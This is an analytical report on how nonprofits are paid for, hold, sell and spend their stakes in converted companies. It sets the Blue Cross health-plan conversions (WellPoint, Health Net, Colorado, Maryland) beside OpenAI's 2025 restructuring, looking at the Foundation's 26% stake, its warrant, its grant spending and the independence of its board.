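*V* is the value today, *CF* is the cash expected in a given year after expenses and investment, *r* is the discount rate, and *n* is the number of years in the detailed forecast. The last term covers all later years, assuming cash grows at a steady rate *g*, which must be lower than *r*. A shortcut called income capitalisation skips the detailed forecast and divides next year's earnings by *r* minus *g*.

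Small changes in the assumptions can change the valuation a lot. Suppose an insurer expects to earn $100 million next year. With a discount rate of 12% and growth of 4%, the shortcut gives $1.25 billion. With 14% and 2%, it gives $833 million, a third less. An outsider would struggle to prove either pair of assumptions wrong. Managers supply the forecasts, so those who want a low sale price can forecast high medical costs. Schramm also thinks the method suits health insurers badly because medical inflation is so volatile.

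An analyst can also compare the nonprofit with similar companies, using either the price-to-earnings ratios of publicly traded firms or the prices paid in recent sales. The result depends heavily on which comparison the analyst chooses. Few Blue Cross plans had changed hands, they differed greatly, and some of the early prices were poor guides. Blue Cross of Georgia earned $17.5 million in 1996 on revenue of $1.3 billion, and the foundation that consumer groups later won from it received $80 million, less than five times that year's earnings. At 15 times earnings, for example, the plan would have been worth about $260 million. An analyst who used the Georgia settlement as a benchmark would have undervalued the next plan as well.

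Comparison with traded shares can also undervalue the charity's business. The market price is for a small holding, which gives its owner no power to choose directors or sell the business. A buyer who wants that power normally pays more per share, and the excess is called the control premium. If a company's shares trade at $10 and a buyer pays $13 each for all of them, the premium is 30%. A charity that sells its whole business should receive this premium, but a valuation based on market prices omits it unless the analyst adds it.

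An auction should make buyers pay the premium, since they are competing for control. Insiders can weaken the auction by inviting few bidders, favouring one that offers them jobs, or agreeing to penalties that make a rival's bid more expensive. The remaining method postpones the valuation. The nonprofit turns its business into a company, keeps the shares and sells them later at whatever price investors will pay. Managers have less influence over that price, but they can still buy shares cheaply before the public can.

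All of these biases arise because a nonprofit's managers have different motives from those of an ordinary company. A company's managers usually own some of it, so a higher price makes them richer. A nonprofit's managers gain nothing from a higher price, and Schramm notes that many would receive a success fee, a bonus for completing the sale at any price. If they will also receive stock in the buyer, they may even benefit from a low price. Investment bankers often earn extra when a deal closes too, so hiring an adviser does not remove the problem unless the adviser's fee does not depend on the outcome.

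### What mistakes cost

In 1984 three senior officials of the Greater Delaware Valley Health Care Center in Pennsylvania bought it from its nonprofit owner for $100,000. State regulators made them pay that sum to other nonprofit health facilities in the area, so on paper the value stayed in charity. Two years later they sold the company on the open market for $20 million. Garigan, who takes the story from Mark Dowie's history of American foundations, adds that the same owners then bought Group Health of St. Louis, a nonprofit health maintenance organisation, for $4 million, which also went to local health charities. A year later investors paid $10 million for a quarter of the stock, valuing the whole company at $40 million. Good management may explain some of these gains, but it is unlikely to explain a 200-fold increase in two years.

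Charity did better from the conversion of Health Net, which had valued itself at $104 million but gave the California Wellness Foundation $300 million plus 80% of its stock. In 1992, 33 executives bought the other 20% for $1.5 million. Four years later their shares were worth more than $300 million, which suggests that the whole company was then worth about $1.5 billion and the foundation's 80% about $1.2 billion. What the foundation actually received depended on when it sold.

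The executives paid $1.5 million for a fifth of the stock, which valued all of it at $7.5 million, far below even the company's own valuation. The $300 million owed to the charity may have left the shares with little value on paper. Even so, the $300,000 invested by Roger Greaves, the former chief executive, grew to more than $30 million.

Regulators had raised Health Net's cash payment to almost three times the company's own figure, but it was still only a fifth of the combined value of the cash and stock four years later. A charity that sells for cash bears the whole loss if the first price is too low, whereas one that keeps 80% of the stock gets back 80% of any later correction. But shares do not protect a charity from getting too small a percentage. If the foundation had kept all the stock, it would also have had the executives' $300 million.

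In exchange, the charity takes on the risk that the company will do badly. It could have invested cash in hundreds of companies, but with shares it depends on one company until it can sell them. Schramm warned that a state paid in the buyer's stock should study the buyer as carefully as any investor would, especially if the deal has no collar, a contract term that limits the loss if the share price falls. Health Net and WellPoint both prospered, so the best-known Californian cases make this risk look smaller than it was.

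Schramm also lists first proposals and final settlements for nine Blue Cross conversions. The charity's share rose in seven, stayed the same in Wisconsin, and fell in Maine from an expected $90–100 million to $80.5 million. Four of the seven increases started from zero, because Connecticut, Georgia, Kentucky and Missouri had originally allowed deals that gave charity nothing.

### Bidding for Colorado and the refusal in Maryland

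The sale of Colorado's Blue Cross plan shows how much competition can raise the price and how a seller can discourage it. In March 1999 the plan dropped an earlier proposal to convert on its own and announced it would join Anthem, which promised at least $100 million for a foundation. The plan had also signed a loan agreement with Anthem. If it withdrew from the deal, it would owe a $6 million break-up fee and a higher interest rate, and if it accepted a better offer, it would have to give Anthem half the difference.

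WellPoint then bid $266 million for the plan, $111 million more than Anthem was to pay. Under the loan agreement, about $55 million of that difference would have gone to Anthem, on top of the fee. WellPoint asked whether the plan meant to enforce these terms, got no answer and withdrew. Community Catalyst reports that WellPoint had promised the foundation only $10 million more than Anthem had.

In August a third insurer, Health Care Service Corporation, offered the foundation $155 million. Anthem, which had promised it $140 million, said it would pay $160 million if the plan stopped considering other offers. The plan refused that condition but let Anthem match the $155 million, and the insurance commissioner approved the sale in November. Consumer groups appealed, arguing that Anthem had shown it was willing to pay $160 million. They lost, and the state's supreme court declined to hear the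 case. Anthem had offered the extra $5 million only in return for ending the auction, which weakened the groups' evidence, although WellPoint's departure had already damaged the auction. Even so, competition and public pressure raised the foundation's money by $55 million in eight months.

In March 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the sale of CareFirst, the nonprofit that owned the Blue Cross plans of Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia. CareFirst had agreed in November 2001 to sell itself to WellPoint for $1.3 billion, and WellPoint had raised its offer to $1.37 billion early in 2003. Larsen objected to the flawed auction, the bonuses executives would collect from the sale, and the board's failure to examine the deal diligently. WellPoint withdrew, and the legislature imposed a moratorium on conversion. The offer was much larger than the price in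 Colorado, but because the auction was badly run, it is weak evidence of what a well-run one would have produced.

Before the deal was announced, Schramm had argued that the usual methods were wrong for CareFirst. His alternative, which he calls community economic value, would count what the public had put into the plan and what the public stood to lose if the new owner raised prices or stopped covering sick people. In 2000 the Maryland plan received about $50 million in state tax exemptions and special hospital discounts, compared with net earnings of $63 million. Few buyers would pay for harm that falls on other people, so this approach is unlikely to predict a sale price. It is more useful for deciding whether to sell, since it can show that a business is worth more to the public as a nonprofit than any bidder will offer.

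### OpenAI's 26% and the share rights

OpenAI's restructuring was closer to Health Net's than to Colorado's because the charity took shares and nobody held an auction, so the argument is mostly about the size of the charity's stake. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion, roughly a fifth of a company then valued at $500 billion. The final figure in October was 26%, or $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. Microsoft had given something up too, since it had claimed about 49% of the profits under the old arrangement, according to The Decoder.

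OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously, but it does not explain how anyone arrived at 26%. The Delaware Attorney General's office (2025) reviewed whether the nonprofit was getting fair treatment, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. The office hired its own bank, which was the right answer to the conflict Schramm describes, but its announcement did not give the bank's estimate. Outsiders can therefore check the process more easily than the 26% figure.

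The Foundation also holds a warrant, which is a right to acquire more shares at a set price in the future. It will receive shares under the warrant only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in 2040, which would require growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price is above that threshold in 2040, the more shares the Foundation receives. OpenAI has not published the number of shares. Raising money by selling new shares does not by itself help meet the condition, because the condition depends on the price of a share rather than the value of the company.

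A tax filing gives the first value for the warrant. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Equity made up $140.2 billion of this, and rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, made up the other $26.8 billion. If $140.2 billion was 26% of the company, the whole was worth about $540 billion, and the equity and rights together came to about 31% of it. The equity figure is firmer because investors were paying money for OpenAI shares, whereas the value of a right that may pay nothing until 2040 depends on a model's assumptions about how widely the share price will swing. The nonprofit began the year with about $14 million on hand, so its own accounts would have been useless as a guide to what it controlled.

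The stake has gained value since, although by less than the headlines about OpenAI suggest. *Sam Altman's OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO, Eyes $850+ Billion Valuation* (Richmond, 2026) put the company at roughly $850 billion in June 2026, after a $122 billion financing round. If that money all bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, its 26% shrank to about 22%, worth some $190 billion. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported the price OpenAI wanted that autumn, but it settled for $1.25 trillion, according to a November Reuters story, *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). On the same assumptions, the Foundation's shares were then worth about $280 billion. The share price had a little more than doubled since the restructuring, still far from tenfold. These figures also apply the price of a small block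 of shares to the whole company, since the $11 billion bought less than 1% of it.

### Whether the nonprofit was paid for what it gave up

Before October 2025 the nonprofit had a different financial claim. OpenAI had capped investors' returns, and the nonprofit was to receive everything above the caps. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofit law at UCLA, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in 2024 that Microsoft could receive up to 100 times its investment. On $10 billion that would be $1 trillion, which she called "a pretty high threshold". The financial columnist Matt Levine put the limit for investors much lower, at about $272 billion.

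The old claim paid the nonprofit nothing extra until profits passed the caps, then all profit above them, while ordinary shares pay the same fraction throughout. If *P* is the total profit ever paid out and *C* is the total of the caps, the old claim was worth *P* − *C* once *P* exceeded *C*, and the new one is worth 0.26 × *P*. The two are equal when *P* is *C* divided by 0.74, which is about $370 billion with Levine's figure for the caps and about $1.35 trillion with caps of $1 trillion. The table applies both cap figures to several outcomes. It leaves out the warrant, later dilution, the timing of payments and anything the nonprofit might have earned below the caps.

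| Total profit paid out | Old claim, caps of $272 billion | Old claim, caps of $1 trillion | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $0 | $0 | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

So the nonprofit gave up most of an enormous but uncertain fortune in exchange for a share of any success. OpenAI's argument for the exchange is that this share is more certain. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", where AGI is the artificial general intelligence in its mission. The warrant gives back part of the extreme upside, but outsiders can't tell how much without knowing the number of shares.

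Critics think the price was far too low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, puts the loss at more than $250 billion and finds a figure above $500 billion plausible. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites his earlier argument that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with over half the shares. These estimates depend on what OpenAI was worth. At its valuation then of $500 billion, half the company was worth $250 billion, which is $120 billion more than the Foundation received. A loss of $250 billion would mean the nonprofit had previously held about three quarters of the value, and a loss above $500 billion is possible only if investors were badly underpricing the company. Mowshowitz does think most of OpenAI's potential profit lies in futures where it earns more than $1 trillion.

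The rise to $1.25 trillion within about a year helps the critics, because the old claim gained most from that kind of growth. But OpenAI might have raised less and grown more slowly if it had kept the caps. The investors who put in $6.6 billion in 2024 wanted the caps gone, and they could demand their money back if OpenAI failed to restructure within two years. Mowshowitz replies that investors who had bought at less than $200 billion were unlikely to ask for a refund at $500 billion, and that OpenAI could have offered new investors uncapped shares without lifting the caps on old ones. The second point is harder to answer, because past investors had already put in their money on capped terms and the public record shows no separate payment for removing their caps.

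Control is even harder to price. When Chan Loui spoke, OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control altogether, and she doubted that any sum could replace a charity's ability to guide the technology's development. The nonprofit's board could also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, after which investors would have received no further share of the profits. The final deal left the Foundation in formal control, so by OpenAI's account the Foundation had sold no control and was owed no premium. But under the new terms, all shareholders receive profits in proportion to their shares, with no cut-off at AGI. Mowshowitz is reasonably happy with the new control rights but considers them weaker than the old ones. If they are weaker, investors gained some freedom from the nonprofit without visibly paying for it.

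In February 2025, a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling interest in OpenAI, the closest thing to a market price for control. The board unanimously rejected the offer as an attempt to disrupt a competitor. It was about 62% of the $156 billion valuation that Chan Loui had cited a few months earlier, though investors were by then discussing much higher figures. The offer is poor evidence of a fair price because Musk owned a rival laboratory and was suing OpenAI at the time. But it set a public figure for the nonprofit's position while the attorneys general were reviewing the restructuring, and accepting much less would have been awkward for them.

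## How the foundation holds, sells and spends its shares

A foundation that receives shares has to sell them before it can use them to make grants. It must decide how fast to sell, and until it finishes, its budget depends on one company's share price. The California HealthCare Foundation sold all its WellPoint stock in less than five years. WellPoint was a listed company, so its securities filings record most of the steps.

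### How WellPoint stock became an endowment

WellPoint sold 20% of its stock to the public in 1993, and its parent, Blue Cross of California, kept the rest. By the conversion in May 1996, Blue Cross held 80 million shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger* (1996). WellPoint's shareholders were to receive $10 in cash and two-thirds of a share in the combined company for each old share. For Blue Cross, that came to about $800 million in cash and 53 million new shares.

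Sullivan reported in *Foundation*, a Los Angeles Business Journal article, that The California Endowment started with $900 million and the California HealthCare Foundation with $2.1 billion. Most of the cash evidently went to the Endowment, while the HealthCare Foundation took the stock. But the HealthCare Foundation had to give the Endowment 80% of what it got for the stock. The audited accounts in its *Health Care in California* therefore record 80% of the shares as property it held as the Endowment's agent.

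The table shows how the foundation's stake shrank. The 1996 share count is an estimate based on the exchange terms, and the later figures come from the foundation's accounts, WellPoint's filings and press reports.

| Date | Shares held | Stake in WellPoint |
|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | 53 million | 80% |
| August 1997 | 29.9 million | 43% |
| April 1998, after a planned sale | 22.9 million | 33% |
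| June 1999 | 17.9 million | 26.5% |
| January 2000 | 4.4 million | 6.7% |
| February 2001 | none | 0% |

The foundation sold in large blocks. In April 1998 it planned to offer 7 million shares for about $470 million, or $67 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shareholder Selling 10% of WellPoint Stock* (1998). In the next big sale, under WellPoint Health Networks' *Stock Purchase Agreement* (1999), the foundation would sell up to 11.5 million shares to the public and up to 2 million back to WellPoint at the same price. WellPoint would issue bonds to pay for its part. This let the foundation sell about a fifth of the company at once without finding outside buyers for all of it.

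In the year to February 2000 it sold 13.5 million shares for $1.07 billion, an average of about $79 each. It sold the last 4.4 million over the following year at an average of about $99. WellPoint also bought some of these, 602,800 shares at just under $87 each, under WellPoint Health Networks' *Stock Purchase Agreement* (2000). The Endowment's part of the proceeds from all the sales was $2.5 billion, which implies a total of about $3.1 billion.

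### The voting trust

Selling the shares took years, during which the foundation was WellPoint's largest shareholder. This worried the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, which owned the Blue Cross name and licensed it to WellPoint. The association wanted each plan free of control by any special interest, and it normally allowed a single shareholder no more than 5% of the votes. *Letter regarding WellPoint* (Sivesind, 2000), written by a lawyer for the company to federal election regulators, explains that no other shareholder had a significant stake, so the foundation's board could have chosen all of WellPoint's directors and taken over its management.

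The association agreed to waive the 5% limit if the foundation put its excess shares into a voting trust, where someone other than the owner votes the shares on agreed terms. The Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association's *California Blue Cross License Addendum* (1997) required the shares the foundation held outside the trust to carry less than 50% of the votes until May 1999, less than 20% until May 2001, and less than 5% after that. If the foundation broke these limits, WellPoint would lose its licence ten days after learning of the breach, unless the other Blue Cross plans voted to excuse it. The Blue Cross name was a large part of WellPoint's value, so breaking the limits would have damaged the foundation's own endowment.

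The trustee was Wilmington Trust Company, a Delaware bank. The California HealthCare Foundation's *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997) told it how to vote on almost everything:

- In elections for WellPoint's board, it voted for the candidates that the board's own nominating process had put forward.
- On mergers and other matters that needed a majority of all outstanding shares, it cast the whole block the way most other shareholders had voted.
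- On other matters, it split the block in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes.

The foundation kept the dividends and could order the trustee to sell shares at any time. It gave up influence but no money.

Stock outside the trust was restricted too. WellPoint Health Networks' *Amended and Restated Voting Agreement* (1997) required the foundation to vote any shares above 5% of the company for the board's nominees, and barred it from calling special shareholder meetings or buying more stock. In August 1997 the foundation owned 43% of WellPoint but could freely vote only about 5% of the company's shares in a board election.

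None of these limits forced the foundation to sell. It could have met every deadline by moving more stock into the trust, and it could have kept collecting dividends indefinitely. By its own account, it sold because the conversion agreements directed it to. A regulator that wants a charity to give up control quickly but sell slowly can therefore use a voting trust. The association also linked the timetable to the makeup of the foundation's board. California HealthCare Foundation's *Amendment No. 1 to the Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* brought the 20% and 5% limits forward if former Blue Cross directors lost their majority.

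### Deadlines in New York and Missouri

Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield, the largest nonprofit health insurer in the country, proposed a stricter timetable in 1996. Empire would give all of its stock to a new foundation, which would have to sell 95% within five years. Lipman (1996), in *Empire Blue Cross tries to avoid common pitfalls*, reported that Empire wanted the stock market to determine its value because other Blue Cross plans had run into trouble by setting their own values.

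Critics feared that the schedule for selling shares would leave the foundation with less money. Mark Scherzer, who represented a coalition of New York health advocates, warned that Empire might time business deals for just after the foundation had sold, which would give new investors gains that should have gone to charity. Peter Newell, an aide in the state assembly, saw a conflict between the directors' duty to get the best return and a rule that made them sell even when they might earn much more by waiting. Buyers who know that an owner must sell by a certain date can also hold out for a lower price, a drawback that neither critic raised.

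Missouri's foundation faced a much shorter deadline, though on a smaller stake. In November 2000 the Missouri Foundation for Health acquired about 15 million shares, or 80.1%, of RightCHOICE, the for-profit subsidiary of the St. Louis Blue Cross plan. It sold 3.85 million of them the following May, which left it with about 57%. WellPoint then bought RightCHOICE, and in January 2002 the foundation exchanged its remaining stock for up to 6.8 million WellPoint shares. WellPoint Health Networks' *Voting Trust Agreement* (2002) required the foundation to deposit all shares above 5% of WellPoint's votes in a trust and cut its total ownership to below 5% within a year.

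Missouri's limit covered everything the foundation owned, so it forced a sale, which California's did not. In return, the foundation could tell the trustee how to vote its shares on a merger or sale that would change control of WellPoint, if the company's board had approved the deal and put it to a shareholder vote. The Californian trust did not provide this right. Owners are most likely to receive a premium price in a takeover, so the right protected the endowment without giving the foundation a say in running the insurer. However, the agreement barred the foundation from soliciting offers for WellPoint.

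### Why the tax class matters

California put the stock and the cash in separate foundations because of tax law. The excess business holdings rule generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to a combined 20% of a company's voting stock. A foundation that receives more as a gift usually has five years to sell the excess, and the tax authority can grant another five if the gift is unusually large or complicated. After that, the foundation owes a 10% tax on the excess, and a 200% tax if it still doesn't sell.

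An 80% stake in WellPoint would have been four times the limit for a private foundation. The HealthCare Foundation instead became a social welfare organisation, to which the rule does not apply. It sold its stock within the five years that tax law would have given a private foundation, but it would not have faced a penalty if a market collapse in the fourth year had delayed the sale. It also avoided the small tax that private foundations pay on their investment income. The Endowment could be an ordinary private foundation because it received cash.

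However, a social welfare organisation also has no minimum payout, so it could hold the stock for decades and give away almost nothing. California dealt with this by contract. According to its accounts, the HealthCare Foundation had to distribute as much as a private foundation would, although it did not face the tax penalties for failing to do so. It could count some transfers to the Endowment towards this amount. In the year to February 2001, its grants, programmes and running costs came to $42.9 million, about 5.4% of its average net assets, so the contract seems to have achieved what the tax rule would have.

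Colorado's Blue Cross plan first proposed a similar arrangement in January 1997, in which two social welfare organisations would receive all the stock of a new holding company. Community representatives objected to parts of the proposal. Four months later, according to Community Catalyst, the insurer offered to sell the stock to the public first and give the net proceeds to a single charity under section 501(c)(3). A charity that receives cash has no excess holdings to dispose of and no reason to avoid private-foundation status, but it misses any rise in the share price after the first day of trading.

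### How fast California made the Endowment spend

California also set a minimum for the Endowment's early grants. The state's corporations commissioner first required it to give away $150 million in 1996, its first year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *CEO’s Departure Caps Period of Transition for California Endowment* (1998). This was a sixth of its starting endowment. The Endowment's officials persuaded the commissioner to spread the sum over three years, with $30 million due in 1996, $50 million in 1997 and $70 million in 1998.

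These grants came on top of the usual 5% payout, and the Endowment was also responsible for millions of dollars in grants on the HealthCare Foundation's behalf. Altogether, it had to give away about three times what the law requires of a private foundation. New private foundations can normally wait a year before they start, but the commissioner's order didn't allow a delay.

The Endowment had neither a full staff nor a settled programme. Its board chair, Leroy Barnes, described "a chicken-and-egg situation" in which it had to hire the right staff for a programme while designing the programme for the staff. To meet the deadlines, it made large grants to community foundations and the University of California, which passed the money on to others. John Gamboa of the Greenlining Institute, a network of community groups, complained that none of these intermediaries was minority-run, although minorities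 made up 51% of the state's population. By November 1998 the Endowment had distributed about $159 million and was preparing another $150 million in grants over six months. It had only recently chosen its four priorities, and its first president had just resigned.

The minimum got money out quickly. Sullivan reported that in the first few months the Endowment made 147 grants worth $32 million, for purposes such as AIDS prevention among Los Angeles teenagers and voicemail for homeless people in Santa Cruz. Its president doubted that its later grants would resemble these. A regulator that imposes such a minimum should therefore expect some poorly chosen grants at first. Starting with a smaller requirement and raising it over several years would reduce the waste.

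### What the OpenAI Foundation has spent

The OpenAI Foundation, as a public charity, had no such requirement. It granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The HealthCare Foundation spent about as much in the year to February 2001, when it had less than $1 billion in assets.

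A private foundation with $167 billion in assets that had to spend 5% of them each year would have to spend $8.35 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2025 were about 0.025% of its assets, or one two-hundredth of the 5% rate.

The comparison is too harsh in some ways. The Foundation had its new stake for only the last two months of 2025. Because the payout rule uses average assets over the year, two months of ownership would imply a payout of roughly $1.4 billion. A private foundation would have until the end of 2026 to spend it. The shares were also unlisted, so the Foundation could not sell some on a stock exchange. But a private foundation has to count unlisted shares as assets in calculating its payout, and OpenAI's investors have been buying such shares privately for years.

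The Foundation's spending in 2026 is the better test. In March its chair announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, the economic effects of AI, AI resilience and community programmes. It hired a chief financial officer and people to lead several of these programmes, and was still looking for an executive director. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

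That is a very large increase in one year and suggests that the Foundation is keeping its March promise, but it is only 0.6% of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. Private foundations can count grants towards the minimum only when they pay them, so on that basis the figure is even lower.

The $1 billion includes the first part of the $25 billion the Foundation has promised. OpenAI declined to give The Chronicle of Philanthropy a timetable for the $25 billion in January 2026, and the March announcement did not set one. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend the full amount. A private foundation with $167 billion in assets would have to spend $25 billion in about three years.

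A stock exchange listing would make it easier to raise the money. In January OpenAI had only explored one, but by June it had filed confidentially for a public offering. It was still selling shares privately in November. Until OpenAI lists, the Foundation can raise cash by selling shares to private investors or back to the company, or by borrowing against its stake. After a listing it could sell much more, though underwriters usually bar large existing shareholders from selling for about the first six months.

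If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, it would also have to reduce its stake. Its original 26% exceeded the usual 20% limit, as would the roughly 22% it may have held after OpenAI's 2026 fundraising. It could sell ordinary stock without losing control, because its power to appoint OpenAI's directors comes from its special Class N shares. The Californian voting trust, by contrast, took away the conversion foundation's votes but left it the financial benefits of its shares.

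### A worked example of selling in stages

The effect of a sale timetable is easiest to see with a simple case. Suppose a foundation starts with $100 billion of one company's stock and sells a fixed fraction of the original shares at the end of each year. The share price stays flat until the third year, when it either halves or doubles before that year's sale, and then stays at the new level. To keep the arithmetic simple, the cash from sales earns nothing and the foundation makes no grants. The value of its cash and remaining shares after the change is

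$$V = S\,[\,kf + (1-kf)\,m\,]$$

*S* is the starting value, *f* is the fraction of the original shares sold each year, *k* is the number of sales before the price changes, and *m* is the new price divided by the old one. Suppose *S* is $100 billion, *f* is a fifth and *k* is 2. When the price changes, the foundation has $40 billion in cash and shares that were worth $60 billion at the old price. If the price halves, the shares are worth $30 billion and the total is $70 billion. If the price doubles, the total is $160 billion.

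| Plan | Price halves in year three | Price doubles in year three |
|---|---|---|
| Sell everything at the start | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Sell a third each year | $83 billion | $133 billion |
| Sell a fifth each year | $70 billion | $160 billion |
| Sell a tenth each year | $60 billion | $180 billion |
| Sell nothing | $50 billion | $200 billion |

If the starting price was fair, so that a buyer could expect neither a gain nor a loss, every plan in the table has the same average outcome, $100 billion. Holding gains $100 billion if the price doubles and loses only $50 billion if it halves, but a fair price must be twice as likely to halve as to double. Selling earlier therefore narrows the range of outcomes without lowering the average. Holding would do better on average if the two cases were equally likely, but the starting price would then have been too low. So a foundation that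 holds for the sake of returns is betting that other investors have underpriced the company.

Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). OpenAI's business had also slowed. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below plan, according to EconoTimes.

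OpenAI still found private investors that November, at a price that made the Foundation's shares worth about $280 billion. If those shares fell by as much as the chip index, the Foundation would lose $70 billion, nearly three times its $25 billion commitment. Because the shares are unlisted, their recorded price can stay the same for months while comparable listed shares fall. The Foundation might learn of a loss only when OpenAI next raised money, too late to sell at the old price.

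### The case for holding and the case for selling

WellPoint is the best example in favour of holding shares. Its shares closed at $32.13 on 29 December 1995 and at $120 about six years later, according to an article on the website of Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group. The 1996 share exchange hardly affects the comparison, because the 1995 price equals about $33 per new share. At $120, the HealthCare Foundation's original 53 million shares would have been worth $6.4 billion, about twice what it received for them. The loss from selling was smaller than that difference, because both foundations could invest the proceeds.

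The same article contains the best argument for selling. On that day in 1995, a planned merger between WellPoint and Health Systems International collapsed. Health Systems International, which Health Net had become after an earlier merger, was trading at $43.25 a share, about $11 above WellPoint. Six years later WellPoint's shares were about $100 higher than its former partner's, which puts the partner's shares at roughly $20. Both companies had come out of nonprofit health plans in the same state, but Health Systems International's shares lost about half their value while WellPoint's more than tripled.

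The California Wellness Foundation owned stock in Health Net, the company that fell. It sold some in the year to June 1998 at a gain of $184.7 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Annual Reports*. If the HealthCare Foundation had held Health Net stock instead, its decision to sell would look wise. A foundation's trustees can't predict better than other investors whether their stock will fall, and if they do know something that the market doesn't, the law may forbid them to trade on it.

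A mixed portfolio can also lose value, though usually less than a single bad stock. The Endowment lost $411 million on its investments in the year to February 2003, equal to 15% of the $2.76 billion that remained, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Annual Reports* (2004). It still awarded $156 million in grants that year.

OpenAI considers it an advantage that the Foundation's wealth depends on the company's success. Taylor wrote that the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the stake will be worth and the more the Foundation will have for its work. A stronger version of this argument is specific to AI. If AI advances quickly, the Foundation may need to spend far more on safety and on helping people who lose their jobs, but OpenAI stock would probably also be worth more, so holding it would work like insurance.

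But AI could do a great deal of harm without making OpenAI rich. A competitor might win the market, an accident might bring lawsuits and strict regulation, or free models might drive prices down. In each case the Foundation would have less money just as the demands on it grew. Holding shares also gives the Foundation a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow fast, even when the Foundation's mission might call for slowing down. The coalition Eyes on OpenAI plans to press the Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse.

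The Foundation's size makes selling harder. Buyers probably exist for a fifth of its stake, which was worth about $56 billion in November 2026, less than half of the $122 billion OpenAI raised earlier that year. But the Foundation would be looking for investors at the same time as the company, which needs their money for computing power. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and they would have to decide which sells first. WellPoint and the HealthCare Foundation also had to coordinate their sales, and a registration rights agreement covered public offerings of the foundation's stock.

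A timetable fixed in advance would ease this conflict and protect the directors from suspicion that they sold on inside information. A rigid schedule can force sales at a bad price, as the New York critics argued. A range would reduce this risk. For example, independent directors could choose to sell between a tenth and a quarter of the original stake each year. California's irregular block sales over five years came close to this in practice. They raised more per share each year from 1998 on, though mostly because the market was rising.

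### A permanent endowment or a deadline for spending it

A foundation that has sold its shares still has to decide how long the money should last. Permanence was the usual choice in health care, where this year's patients have no better claim to the money than the next generation's. The California Endowment received about $3.4 billion from the conversion, counting its starting money and its part of the WellPoint sales. It now describes itself as having more than $3 billion, after nearly three decades of grants, but prices have roughly doubled since the late 1990s, so the endowment buys only about half as much as it did then.

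To keep its purchasing power, a foundation must earn enough to cover both its spending and inflation. If it spends 5% a year and prices rise by 3%, its investments have to return about 8%. A foundation willing to use up its money can spend much more each year. A fund of $100 billion earning 5% a year after inflation could support spending of $5 billion a year forever, about $8 billion a year for 20 years, or about $13 billion a year for ten.

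Mark Smith, the HealthCare Foundation's first president, explained why a foundation might not want to spend quickly. Health care in California was a $100 billion industry, and he told Sullivan that, by his estimate, the foundations would account for only about 3% of it even if they spent everything in one year. He preferred to fund work that governments and companies were not already paying for. The HealthCare Foundation was also contractually required to keep a net worth of at least $400 million for six years, because it had promised to cover WellPoint's tax bill if the tax authority decided that the conversion was taxable after all.

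The case for a spending deadline is stronger for AI resilience than for health. If the next ten or twenty years will largely determine how safely people develop AI, money a foundation saves for 2060 will come too late to affect the outcome. Curing diseases, the OpenAI Foundation's other main cause, is less urgent because medical research will still need money in 2060. The foundation could therefore spend its AI resilience money within a fixed period and keep a longer-lasting fund for medicine.

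Fast spending also has limits. Even the 5% minimum on $280 billion would be $14 billion a year, far more than all donors together now spend on AI safety. The foundation would run out of trained researchers and capable organisations to fund well before it ran out of money. The Endowment had trouble giving away far smaller sums in a much larger field. A foundation that expects this problem can still sell its shares early and hold the proceeds in safer investments until there is enough good work to fund.

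## How boards are chosen and kept separate from the company

A foundation's directors decide when to sell its shares in the company and how quickly to spend the money. If they also run the company, they may put off a sale that would lower the share price, or prefer grants that help the company's business. In the health conversions, regulators and consumer groups therefore fought over who could sit on the new boards. The same issue arises with OpenAI, where nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, although the foundation's recruitment notice of August 2026 called it a separate nonprofit that "operates independently in support of its charitable mission".

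### Four tests of independence

Almost any foundation can call itself independent. Outsiders can check the claim with four questions:

- Who appoints the foundation's directors, and who can remove them?
- Who may not serve? The company's executives, directors and staff are the obvious cases.
- Who pays the directors and staff, and do any of them own shares in the company?
- Who reviews a decision in which a director has a personal interest, and does that director take part in it?

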